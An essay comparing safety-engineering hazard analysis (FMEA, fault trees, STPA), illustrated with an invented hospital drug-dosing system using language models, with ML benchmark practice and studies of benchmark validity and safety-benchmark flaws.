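# What machine learning research lacks from hazard analysis in safety engineering

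## What hazard analysis is, and how its three main methods work

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Engineers try to do it before the system goes into use, while changing the design is still cheap. Nancy Leveson, of MIT's aeronautics department, describes it in *An STPA Primer* (2013) as "investigating an accident before it happens". The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists it as the first step in the usual functional safety assessment, the procedure engineers use to establish that a safety-critical system is safe enough. The later steps (rating the risks, devising safeguards, writing safety requirements, designing, testing, monitoring, certifying) all start from the hazards it identifies.

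Machine learning (ML) produces software by fitting it to data instead of writing out its rules. ML researchers mostly judge the result by a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare models. A score of 99% on a set of questions about drug doses means that the model got one question in a hundred wrong. The score does not show which questions those were, who would have acted on the answers, or whether anything would have stopped them from doing so. Even more is missing for a general-purpose model, which is a trained model, such as a large language model, that people put to many uses its makers did not list. Its surroundings differ from one use to the next, while its benchmark score stays the same.

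### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

In hazard analysis, a *loss* is an outcome that the people concerned regard as unacceptable. Losses can include a polluted river, a leak of private data or a failed mission, as well as death and injury. A *hazard* is a state of the system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to a loss. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for people who carry out such analyses, give the example of a nuclear plant, where a release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether anyone dies from the release depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers may not control, but they do control the release itself. Treating hazards separately from losses helps designers focus on what they can still change.

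By this definition, "brake failure" is one possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. The hazard is that the vehicle gets too close to an obstacle, and an analyst who begins with the brakes will easily overlook its other causes. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, because although it can end in a loss, an airline cannot prevent it and still operate.

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) defines a *failure* more narrowly, as a part not performing, or being unable to perform, the function set by its requirements. *Reliability* is the probability that the part keeps meeting its requirements over a given time and under given conditions. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they worked as designed even though that was not enough to prevent the crash.

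A system can therefore be unsafe even when every part of it is reliable. Leveson's standard example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the landing legs signalled touchdown. The legs also normally produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, but the software requirements did not mention this. Although the legs and the software both met their specifications, the software treated the spurious signals as a touchdown and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

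*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) recounts an accident at a chemical plant in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. It did so when a signal indicated low oil in a gearbox, but catalyst had just entered the reactor and the cooling flow had only begun to rise. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere. A more reliable computer would not have prevented the accident, because this one did what it was programmed to do.

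Extra reliability can even make an accident worse. Thicker walls make a pressure tank less likely to burst, but when it does, it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage. A system with unreliable parts can also be safe if those parts fail into a harmless state, and human operators have averted accidents by ignoring procedures that did not fit the situation.

*Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in products, applies the distinction to learned models. It observes that discussions of safety in ML quickly turn to accuracy and robustness, which are both aspects of reliability. Better accuracy means fewer wrong outputs. Formally, robustness requires that f(x) = f(x′) whenever the inputs x and x′ are less than some distance ε apart, so that slightly blurring a photograph of a stop sign does not change the model's answer. A model could satisfy this condition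 and still give the same wrong answer for every version of the photograph. Neither accuracy nor robustness covers what the rest of the system does with a wrong answer.

Nothing can count as a failure unless someone has stated or assumed a requirement. A learned model never has a full set of requirements. As the National Academies point out, its data specify what it should do, and no one can collect data for every possible input. We can say that a model failed by suggesting a certain drug dose only if someone has decided, independently of the model, what a right dose would have been.

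### Where the methods came from

FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) is the oldest of the three main methods. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates it to 1949 but warns that sources disagree about the year and the inventor. Some credit Ford with creating it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) set out a version for all its departments and agencies. Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman I missile, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*. NASA was slow to adopt them. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, recount that an early estimate of the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and safely back was unacceptably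 low, which discouraged the agency from making such calculations until after the Challenger accident of 1986. Until then, it relied on FMEA and other methods that don't use probabilities. The third method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that Leveson published in 2004.

The differences between the three methods are clearest when all three are applied to the same system. The example here is an invented hospital ward that gives a certain drug by infusion pump, and all the numbers for it are assumptions. A language model reads the patient's record and suggests a dose. A second model, the checker, compares the suggestion with the patient's data and the hospital's dosing rules, then releases or blocks it. A nurse reviews the released dose and confirms it, and the pump starts. The loss to prevent is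 injury or death, caused by the drug or by the lack of it. Two hazards can lead to this loss: the patient receives more of the drug than they can tolerate in their present condition, or less than they need.

### FMEA: from the part to the harm

FMEA works forward from the parts. The team lists every part or step of the system and, for each one, its failure modes, which are the ways it could fail to do its job. The language model on the ward, for example, might misplace a decimal point, treat a weight in pounds as kilograms, overlook an allergy, or return no answer. The checker, the nurse, the pump and the patient record each get their own list. For every failure mode, the team notes the likely causes, the effect on the next step, the effect on the patient, and any existing safeguard.

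What counts as a failure mode depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish a failure's *mechanism*, *mode* and *effect*, and show that a single event can be all three at different levels. On the ward, a weight recorded in pounds in a field meant for kilograms is a failure mode of the patient record. For the dosing system, it is a mechanism, one way an overdose could happen. For whoever maintains the ward's scales, it is an effect of a wrong setting. An FMEA team therefore has to agree on its level of detail early, or the table will list the same event under different names.

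A complete table for even a small system is long, and the team has to decide what to deal with first. A common way is to give each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10. Severity rates how bad the effect is. Occurrence rates how often the failure comes up. Detection rates how hard it is to notice the failure before it does damage, so a *high* detection score means a failure that easily slips through. Multiplication gives the risk priority number:

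risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

One entry in the ward's table is for the language model misplacing a decimal point and suggesting ten times the right dose. This could kill the patient, so its severity is 9. It happens rarely (2), and the checker's rule about maximum doses almost always catches it (2). Another entry is for the model rounding the dose down a little too far, which gives the patient a less comfortable night. This error has a severity of 3, happens fairly often (6), and is just as easy to notice (2).

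9 × 2 × 2 = 36

3 × 6 × 2 = 36

The rare error that might kill someone and the frequent one that disrupts a night's sleep get the same number, so a team that works through the list by number has no reason to address either one first.

The fault lies in multiplying the scores, which are only ranks. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but nobody has established that it is three times as bad, as the multiplication implies. Very different failures can also get the same number. Twenty-one combinations of scores give 36, including 9 × 4 × 1, a grave failure that happens occasionally and that anyone would spot, and 1 × 4 × 9, a trivial one that nobody would notice. Small disagreements can change the result a lot. If one member of the team persuades the others that the decimal error deserves a 3 for detection instead of a 2, its number rises from 36 to 54. And only 120 of the whole numbers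 from 1 to 1,000 are products of three scores, so a figure like 54 is much less precise than it looks.

The table is still useful for sorting failures, and a team can read the severity column on its own before it looks at the products, which puts the decimal error at the top. This is close to the older military practice. *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* has the analyst rank each failure by a severity classification of its effect and identify the single points of failure, where one fault is enough to bring the system down.

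The detection score has a different limitation. The team gave the decimal error a 2 because the checker almost always catches it, which assumes the checker is working. Further down the table, the entry "checker releases a wrong dose" will look fairly harmless because the language model seldom suggests a wrong dose and the nurse may also catch it. Each row considers one failure and assumes the other parts work. But several things have to go wrong together for a wrong dose to reach the patient, and the table has no natural place for such combinations. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn against combining FMEAs into a larger model to get around this, because an FMEA does not record how its causes relate to one another.

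### Fault trees: from the harm to its causes

In a fault tree, the analyst works in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event, called the top event, back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. On the ward, the top event could be "the patient receives a wrong dose of the drug". That wording is probably too loose, because it leaves open how wrong the dose must be and at what point it counts. A better version would be "the pump delivers a dose that differs by more than 20% from the right one for the patient's condition at that time". According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, analysts define the top event incorrectly surprisingly often, which makes everything below it in the tree incorrect too.

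From there the analyst works down one small step at a time and asks only for the *immediate* causes, because people who jump ahead to a cause they suspect tend to miss others. The handbook's example is a tap that gives no water. The immediate cause is either that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. The water company may turn out to have shut off the supply, but that is not the immediate cause. If no water is reaching the tap, then either the next valve up the line is blocked or no water is reaching that valve.

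Two kinds of gate connect the events. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens, and the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. On the ward, the language model suggests a wrong dose if it misreads the weight, applies the wrong dosing rule, or makes an arithmetic error (an OR gate). The wrong dose reaches the patient if the language model suggests it, the checker releases it, and the nurse confirms it (an AND gate).

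Once the tree is complete, the analyst can read off its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. Each one on the ward has three members, for example "model misreads the weight, checker releases the dose, nurse confirms it". A cut set with a single member would be a single point of failure and would deserve attention first. If the hospital let staff switch off the checker during busy nights, two failures would be enough to cause the top event on those nights, and the analyst could see this from the tree before assigning any probabilities.

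The numbers come next. At an OR gate the probabilities roughly add, provided they are small. If the model misreads the weight in 0.4% of cases, picks the wrong rule in 0.3% and slips in the arithmetic in 0.3%, it errs in about 1%. At an AND gate the probabilities multiply, provided the events are independent. Suppose that the checker misses 10% of wrong doses and that the nurse, independently, misses 10% of those that get through to her. Then a wrong dose reaches the patient in

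0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of cases, or one in 10,000. Three mediocre safeguards seem to have made an excellent one.

Everything hangs on the word "independently". Suppose that the checker comes from the same maker as the first model and learned from much the same text. An abbreviation that confuses one of them will then tend to confuse the other. The 10% may have come from an honest test, in which engineers gave the checker a mixed bag of wrong doses and it caught nine out of ten. But the AND gate calls for a different quantity: the share of *this model's* wrong doses that the checker misses. If the two models share their weak spots, that share could be far higher. Put it at 80%:

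0.01 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0008

The nurse's figure may not hold still either. Even now, out of every thousand suggestions ten are wrong and the checker stops two of them, so she meets a wrong dose about once in 125 confirmations. With a good checker it would be about once in a thousand. Day after day the screen is right, and it would not be strange if she came to look less hard. If she ends up missing half of the wrong doses, the result is

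0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.004

or one in 250, which is forty times the original estimate. The language model's error rate has not moved at all. It was 1% at the start and it is 1% now, and its benchmark score would be the same as well. To get back to one in 10,000 by improving the model alone, its makers would have to bring its error rate down from 1% to 0.025%.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. The problem is old and isn't specific to AI. Stamatelatos and colleagues list causes such as undetected design flaws, valves installed backwards, maintenance mistakes, and vibration or moisture that affects several components at once. In their example, three components each fail once in a thousand times, and the system fails only if all three do. If the failures are independent, the chance of system failure is 0.001 × 0.001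 × 0.001, or one in a billion. If 1% of the failures have a cause that also makes the other two components fail, the chance becomes 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times greater. Even if only one failure in a thousand has a shared cause, the system still fails a thousand times as often as it would if all failures were independent. Adding a fourth identical component would hardly help. The handbook advises analysts to include a separate common-cause event wherever a design relies on identical active parts, and to suspect one whenever the members of a cut set look alike. The second piece of advice applies to two language models used in a row, because they are similar components.

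Leveson doubts that it is ever safe to assume independence. She makes this point in *An STPA Primer* about the "Swiss cheese" picture of accidents, in which each defence is a slice with holes and harm gets through only when the holes line up. The picture treats the slices as independent, which she considers highly unlikely in any real system. The ward's arithmetic supports her only by showing how much a wrong assumption would matter. A hospital would have to measure how often two particular models make the same mistakes.

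Fault trees have other inherent limits. Each tree covers one top event and only the faults the analyst considered realistic. Every event either happens or doesn't, so the analyst has to count a slightly wrong dose as either correct or wrong. According to the NASA handbook, analysts generally leave out human "errors of commission", in which someone does something inappropriate instead of omitting a step, because the list of them has no obvious end. A fault tree would therefore probably not include a nurse who distrusts the tool and replaces a correct dose with a wrong one. Analysts also have to cut feedback loops, since otherwise an event would be among its own causes.

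That last rule matters for the nurse. Her vigilance depends on the tool's record, and the harm the tool does depends on her vigilance. The tree reduces this loop to a single number, 10% or 50%, and doesn't show how one becomes the other. Leveson holds that such changes are typical of serious accidents. Defences weaken as people adapt to pressure to work faster and spend less, and each adaptation seems reasonable to those who make it. Before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the plant's owners had shut off the refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut the workforce. Together these decisions left the plant in a state where almost any slip could have set off the disaster, though none of them caused it alone.

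She also complains that many fault trees contain boxes labeled "Software Fails". She calls these boxes useless and misleading, because most accidents that involve software happen while it is doing what its engineers intended. The complaint needs adjusting for learned models, since a language model can give an answer that nobody intended. It still applies to a box labeled "model suggests a wrong dose" if the analyst does not ask what would lead the model to do so.

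### STPA: from the harm to the commands that allow it

STPA is based on a different model of accidents, STAMP, which treats safety as a matter of control. A system is safe as long as something keeps it within certain limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate, whether because a part broke, a command came at the wrong moment or a manager cut the staff. A controller can be a person, a piece of software or an institution. It sends commands, called *control actions*, to a process and receives feedback about what the process is doing. It also has a *process model*, which is its representation of the current state of the process. If that model is out of date, the controller can send the wrong command even when it is working properly.

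Leveson and Thomas give the example of a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers are dangerous in the air, so the software was designed to keep them shut until switches registered weight on the wheels. The aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind and the switches did not activate, so the software wrongly treated it as still in the air and kept the reversers shut. The pilots wrongly expected the reversers to deploy as usual, and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. The engines instead drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

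An STPA has four steps. In the first, the people with a stake in the system say which losses they want to prevent, and the analysts derive the hazards from these. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list of hazards short (seven to ten at most), naming no components in it, and avoiding the word "unsafe", which doesn't specify what would be unsafe. The two hazards of the ward, too much of the drug and too little, meet these criteria. The analysts then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as that the patient must not receive more of the drug than they can tolerate in their present condition. Constraints can also cover what must happen after something has gone wrong. For example, if an overdose begins, someone must notice and stop it before it does lasting damage.

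The second step is to draw the control structure, a map of who or what directs each process and what information comes back. On the ward, the hospital's drug committee is at the top. It decides which drugs the tool may handle and what nurses must check, and it receives incident reports in return. The nurse controls the pump and watches the patient and the monitors. The language model and the checker sit between the patient record and the nurse. They pass doses on to her, and the checker can hold one back. An arrow means only that a command or a piece of information *can* travel that way, not that anyone will obey the command or that the information will be right. Drawing the map can still be enough to expose a gap. Here the committee hears about overdoses, but no arrow carries reports of the wrong doses that the nurse caught, so the committee cannot notice that she is catching fewer of them.

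In the third step, the analysts ask how each command on the map could create a hazard. There are four ways, and the nurse's command to run the infusion illustrates them all.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example on the ward |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command, and this creates a hazard | The nurse does not start the infusion when the patient needs the drug |
| The controller gives the command, and this creates a hazard | The nurse starts the infusion at a dose too high for the patient's weight |
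| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse starts the infusion before the previous dose has cleared the patient's body |
| The command stops too soon or goes on too long | The nurse lets the infusion run on after the patient has had the full dose |

Stopping a machine from acting can also be unsafe, as the top row of the table shows. A checker that blocked every suggestion would never let through an overdose, but it would leave patients without treatment.

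Every entry has to state the real circumstances that make the command hazardous, because a command that was hazardous in all circumstances would be left out of the design. For example, a proper entry would be "The nurse starts the infusion at a dose too high for the patient's weight". An entry should not say "The nurse starts the infusion because she wrongly thinks that the dose is right", since that gives an explanation, which belongs to the next step. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds "provably complete", but this describes the categories and does not guarantee that a team will think of every case within them. The Carnegie Mellon chapter states outright that no hazard analysis technique can guarantee finding all the hazards.

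STPA also handles existing safeguards differently from the older methods. In an FMEA, a good checker lowers the detection score, and in a fault tree it contributes a factor of 0.1. In STPA, it gets no credit at this stage. Analysts record the nurse's hazardous command even if a safeguard would probably catch it, because the safeguard may fail. The drawback is that STPA yields no probabilities. Analysts can rank their findings by the severity of the resulting losses, but they cannot say that one is forty times as likely as another, which a hospital with money for only one improvement might well want to know.

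The fourth step is to write loss scenarios. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one. Others explain how a correct command could be carried out improperly. For example, the nurse confirms the right dose, but a kink in the line makes the pump deliver it too slowly. For the first kind, Leveson and Thomas have analysts look for a breakdown of the controller, a flaw in how it makes decisions, a bad instruction from another controller, or a faulty process model. A process model can be wrong because the feedback is incorrect, arrives late, or never arrives, because the controller misinterprets or ignores correct feedback, or because the system was designed without that feedback.

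Suppose the analysts apply this list to the second row of the table, the dose too high for the patient's weight. They might arrive at this scenario. The drug requires 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The patient could not stand when he arrived, so someone estimated his weight and entered 80 kilograms. At 9.00 the language model reads the record and suggests 160 milligrams. At 9.10 a colleague weighs the patient with a bed scale and corrects the entry to 60 kilograms. At 9.15 the checker checks the suggestion against the data the language model used, finds that 160 milligrams is the right dose for 80 kilograms, and releases it. At 9.20 the nurse sees the patient's name, the drug, the dose and the checker's approval. Everything meets the procedure's requirements, so she confirms. The right dose for 60 kilograms is 120 milligrams, so the patient gets a third too much.

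No part has failed. The language model gave the correct answer for the record it read, and the same answer would have counted as correct on a benchmark question with the same details. The checker made the comparison it was designed to make, the record showed the correction at once, and the nurse followed the rules. The error rates in the fault tree do not cover this case either, because the 1% is the rate at which the model gets the dose wrong from the data it is given.

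An experienced analyst could have found this with the older methods. An FMEA could include a row for "weight goes out of date", though it is hard to say which part would have failed. A fault tree could include it too, since Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish a failure from a *fault*, which can be correct behaviour at the wrong time. Their example is a drawbridge that opens correctly on a command that the attendant should not have given. STPA has an advantage in a case like this because it requires analysts to ask where each item in a controller's picture of the world, including the patient's weight, comes from and what would happen if it came late.

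The analysts turn the answer into a requirement that the pump must not start if the weight in the record differs from the weight used to calculate the dose. They then go back to the table, because the requirement adds a new situation in which the pump won't start. If a corrected weight blocks an infusion at night and nobody on the ward knows how to get a new dose from the tool, the patient goes without the drug, which was the other hazard on the list.

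## What studies of papers and benchmarks show about ML research

To claim progress on a benchmark, researchers first choose an ability to measure, collect tasks that seem to require it, and fix a rule for scoring the answers. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the ability is mathematical reasoning, and an answer earns a point only if it exactly matches the stored one. The researchers then rank the models by their average score across all the problems. If a new method ranks first, they have the main result of a paper.

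Averaging a benchmark's item scores loses information about harm, because every item has the same weight. In the previous section's hospital example, a misplaced decimal point had a severity of 9 and a slightly low dose had a severity of 3. Either error would lose one point on a benchmark of dosing questions.

Safety engineers start from the harms and, according to a National Academies committee, change the design until the risk falls below the level society tolerates. The committee says ML researchers have looked almost entirely at how components perform in isolation, and do not generally use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) or write formal specifications. This is the committee's expert judgement, not a count, and it covers physical systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids, not chatbots.

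Researchers still have good reasons to rely on benchmarks. Benchmarks are cheap to run, anyone can repeat a public one, and rival groups can use it to settle which method works better without trusting each other. They can also reveal abilities that nobody predicted. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet recognised objects in the photographs of the ImageNet benchmark far more accurately than any earlier method, and the National Academies treat that result as the turning point for deep neural networks in computer vision. Hazard analysis could not have revealed this ability, because it starts from what a system is supposed to do.

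### What influential papers mention

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 editions of two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, over 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every quality the sentences presented as desirable.

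Performance came up in 96% of the 100 papers, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No need in society that the work might serve was mentioned in 68%, and only 15% explained, even partly, how the work would serve one. Two papers mentioned that the work could have negative effects, and one of them discussed those effects. Pairs of annotators read 40% of the papers separately. They agreed substantially about social needs and negative effects, and moderately about which values a paper contained.

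Nobody can list the hazards of a faster training algorithm until someone builds it into a system, so the 98 papers that don't mention possible harms don't show that researchers ignored hazards they should have analysed. The sample also ends in 2019, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use. Highly cited papers are not typical, but they do indicate what the field rewarded. A paper could pass review at the best conferences and become one of the most cited of its year without mentioning what might go wrong.

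### Whether a benchmark measures what it is named after

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the benchmarks themselves. It used keywords, a language model and human screening to narrow 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed these for *construct validity*, which means whether a score is good evidence about what the benchmark is meant to measure.

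About half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence on this point. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, in which researchers take the items that are easiest to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the score won't predict how a model handles harder numbers.

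Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Suppose one model gets 90% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and another gets 91%. If the two scores are independent, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 2.6 percentage points, so the second model may not be better. Comparing the models question by question can narrow this margin. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, rightly warns against reading too much into the 16%, because many of the untested differences may be real even though the articles have not shown it. When Bean and colleagues had 46 of the articles reviewed twice, the reviewers agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

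Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that nearly half had become saturated, meaning that the top five models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart reliably. They note that this can be good news, because if the benchmark was valid, its task may be solved. The remaining errors no longer help rank the models, but a safety engineer would want to start with them.

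### Benchmarks that claim to measure safety

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks and finds that 79% score each item only as a pass or a fail, ignoring how severe the failure would be. It argues that the field overlooks decades of established work on modelling and reducing risk, and recommends scoring severity and likelihood, as safety engineers do.

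In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether a better safety score reflects any work on safety, using several dozen language models. They first gave each model a general capability score, calculated from its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. This score was the first principal component of those results, the single weighted combination that captures the most variation between models (about 70% in this case). They then measured how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, using a rank correlation that runs from −100% for opposite orders to 100% for identical ones.

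| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

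Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability, so a developer could report progress on safety just by training a larger model. That progress can still be real. A model that knows more pharmacology will probably suggest fewer wrong doses, which benefits patients whatever the developer's motives. Ren and colleagues object to counting this as safety research, because it would have happened anyway. The bottom rows of the table show that capability also makes some hazards worse. They also support the use of benchmarks, since establishing the pattern required running the same easy-to-run tests on many models.

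The name of a safety benchmark can also be a poor guide to what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked the models alike, but benchmarks for the same safety property often did not, particularly for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content. In one comparison, benchmarks that used another language model to grade answers resembled each other more than benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing did.

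A benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. BBQ, for example, is a benchmark for social bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. They caution, though, that weak correlations between bias benchmarks don't necessarily mean the benchmarks are flawed. "Bias" may cover several distinct problems, so two sound benchmarks could disagree because they measure different ones.

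The scoring rule can go wrong even when the subject is clear. R-Judge is a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. Its headline score, called F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated what a program would get if it labelled everything unsafe. It would catch every unsafe record, so its recall would be 1. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, its precision would be 0.527:

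2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

R-Judge tested whether 21 models could tell safe records from unsafe ones. A program that labels every record unsafe would be like a medication checker on a hospital ward that blocks every dose, yet it would get a higher main score than five of the models, all of which could tell the records apart to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models across three benchmarks for the safety of agents. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, getting only 4% of them right. These results are compatible because the benchmarks test different behaviour, and an agent can do well on AgentHarm by refusing a harmful task or by being too weak to finish it. But a developer who chose a model by either score alone would be badly informed.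 The study is limited to models from 2024 and 2025, and to one run of each model on each benchmark. Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks with seven models, but it disappeared with 18.

Some benchmarks hold up well under this kind of scrutiny. OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, ranked models much as the other over-refusal benchmark did, and quite differently from capability tests. It measures one half of the checker's problem, and a benchmark for refusing harmful requests measures the other, so anyone who reads both scores will notice a model that blocks everything. Outsiders could find the flaws in BBQ and R-Judge only because both are public and repeatable. They could not have found flaws in a hazard analysis kept in a company's files.

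### What a perfect score leaves open

The National Academies illustrate the gap between machine learning research and safety engineering by comparing accuracy on a benchmark with a safety requirement. The best image-recognition model they cite, from 2019, labels 97.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, which is an error rate of 3%. A common requirement for a safety-critical system that contains an algorithm is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The model's error rate is 30 million times higher, so a few more points on ImageNet would not matter much.

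The two figures measure slightly different things, since a wrong label doesn't always cause an accident and the requirement applies to the whole system. Engineers can add radar, or have the component hand over when it is unsure. If six components were each wrong 3% of the time and their errors were independent, all six would be wrong together less than once in a billion times. But that calculation can be wrong when components share a weakness, as the ward's two language models did.

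Testing alone could hardly establish a rate that low. Suppose that a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect run, at 95% confidence, is the one at which such a run would have a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

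Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A model that gets all 10,000 test items right could therefore still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that is 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. A model that fails once in 10,000 times, or 1,000 times a day at that usage, would still have a 37% chance of a perfect run. To support a rate of one in a billion, testers would need about 3 billion trials without a failure. Most of the 3,000 failures might do no harm, and estimating the probability of harm from a failure rate takes further assumptions, which a later section examines.

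The bound also applies to real use only if the test items come from the same population as real cases. Suppose that 2% of the ward's patients have their weight recorded in pounds, that the test contains no such record, and that the model gets half of these cases wrong. The model could pass all 10,000 test items and still fail in 1% of real cases. At 10 million uses a day, that would be 100,000 failures, over thirty times what the bound seemed to allow.

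Few benchmarks come close to meeting this condition. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 17.1% of benchmarks drew even some of their items at random from a defined range of tasks. The items may not be independent either. Testers might make 10,000 items by varying the names and numbers in 100 questions. If a model that can answer one version of a question can answer them all, the testers have in effect run 100 trials, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 3%. Models may also have been trained on the questions. Bean and colleagues note that scores drop significantly when researchers replace GSM8K's problems with new ones of the same kind. People who want to misuse a model also keep trying requests until one works, so their requests are not a random sample.

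Faulty benchmark items also make rare failures harder to measure. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an automated check of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and highest in safety and alignment (42.2%), where tasks often need complicated settings and subtle grading. The auditing tool will have made mistakes too, but if even one item in a hundred has a wrong answer key, nobody can use the raw score to look for failures that happen once in 10,000 times.

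Testing a model on unusual cases is still useful. If the ward's engineers suspect that pounds are a problem, they will learn more from 50 records in pounds than from 10,000 ordinary ones. To estimate the ward's failure rate, they also need to know how often such records occur there. The National Academies propose benchmarks along these lines for safety-critical uses. Each would divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each one. Researchers would have to keep the risk (severity times probability) low however often the different scenarios came up. A hazard analysis is needed first to identify the scenarios.

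### Applying risk analysis to the benchmarks

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied the engineers' method to benchmarks. Their project, BenchRisk, resembles an FMEA in which the system is the benchmark and the unwanted effect is somebody drawing a wrong conclusion from it, such as that a model is safe for a certain use. They used the documentation of 26 well-known benchmarks to compile 57 failure modes and 196 measures that would make these failures less likely or less serious.

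Every failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1, and a likelihood that starts at 1, the worst case. One of them is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like, and so adjust a model until it scores well. Its severity is 0.8. If the benchmark's owners restrict who can run it and when, the likelihood falls by 70%, and the risk drops from 0.8 to

0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

The benchmark gets the difference, 0.56, as points. McGregor and colleagues add up the points under five headings and convert them to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 would mean the owners had dealt with every known risk.

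No benchmark scored well on every measure. AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, had the highest average, 74, but scored only 51 for comprehensiveness, which measures whether a benchmark's items cover what it claims to cover. MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, averaged 40, and GSM8K averaged 31. The owners of 16 of the 26 benchmarks had done nothing about the risk that the task was too broad to cover properly. That risk is hard to avoid when the model being tested is general-purpose.

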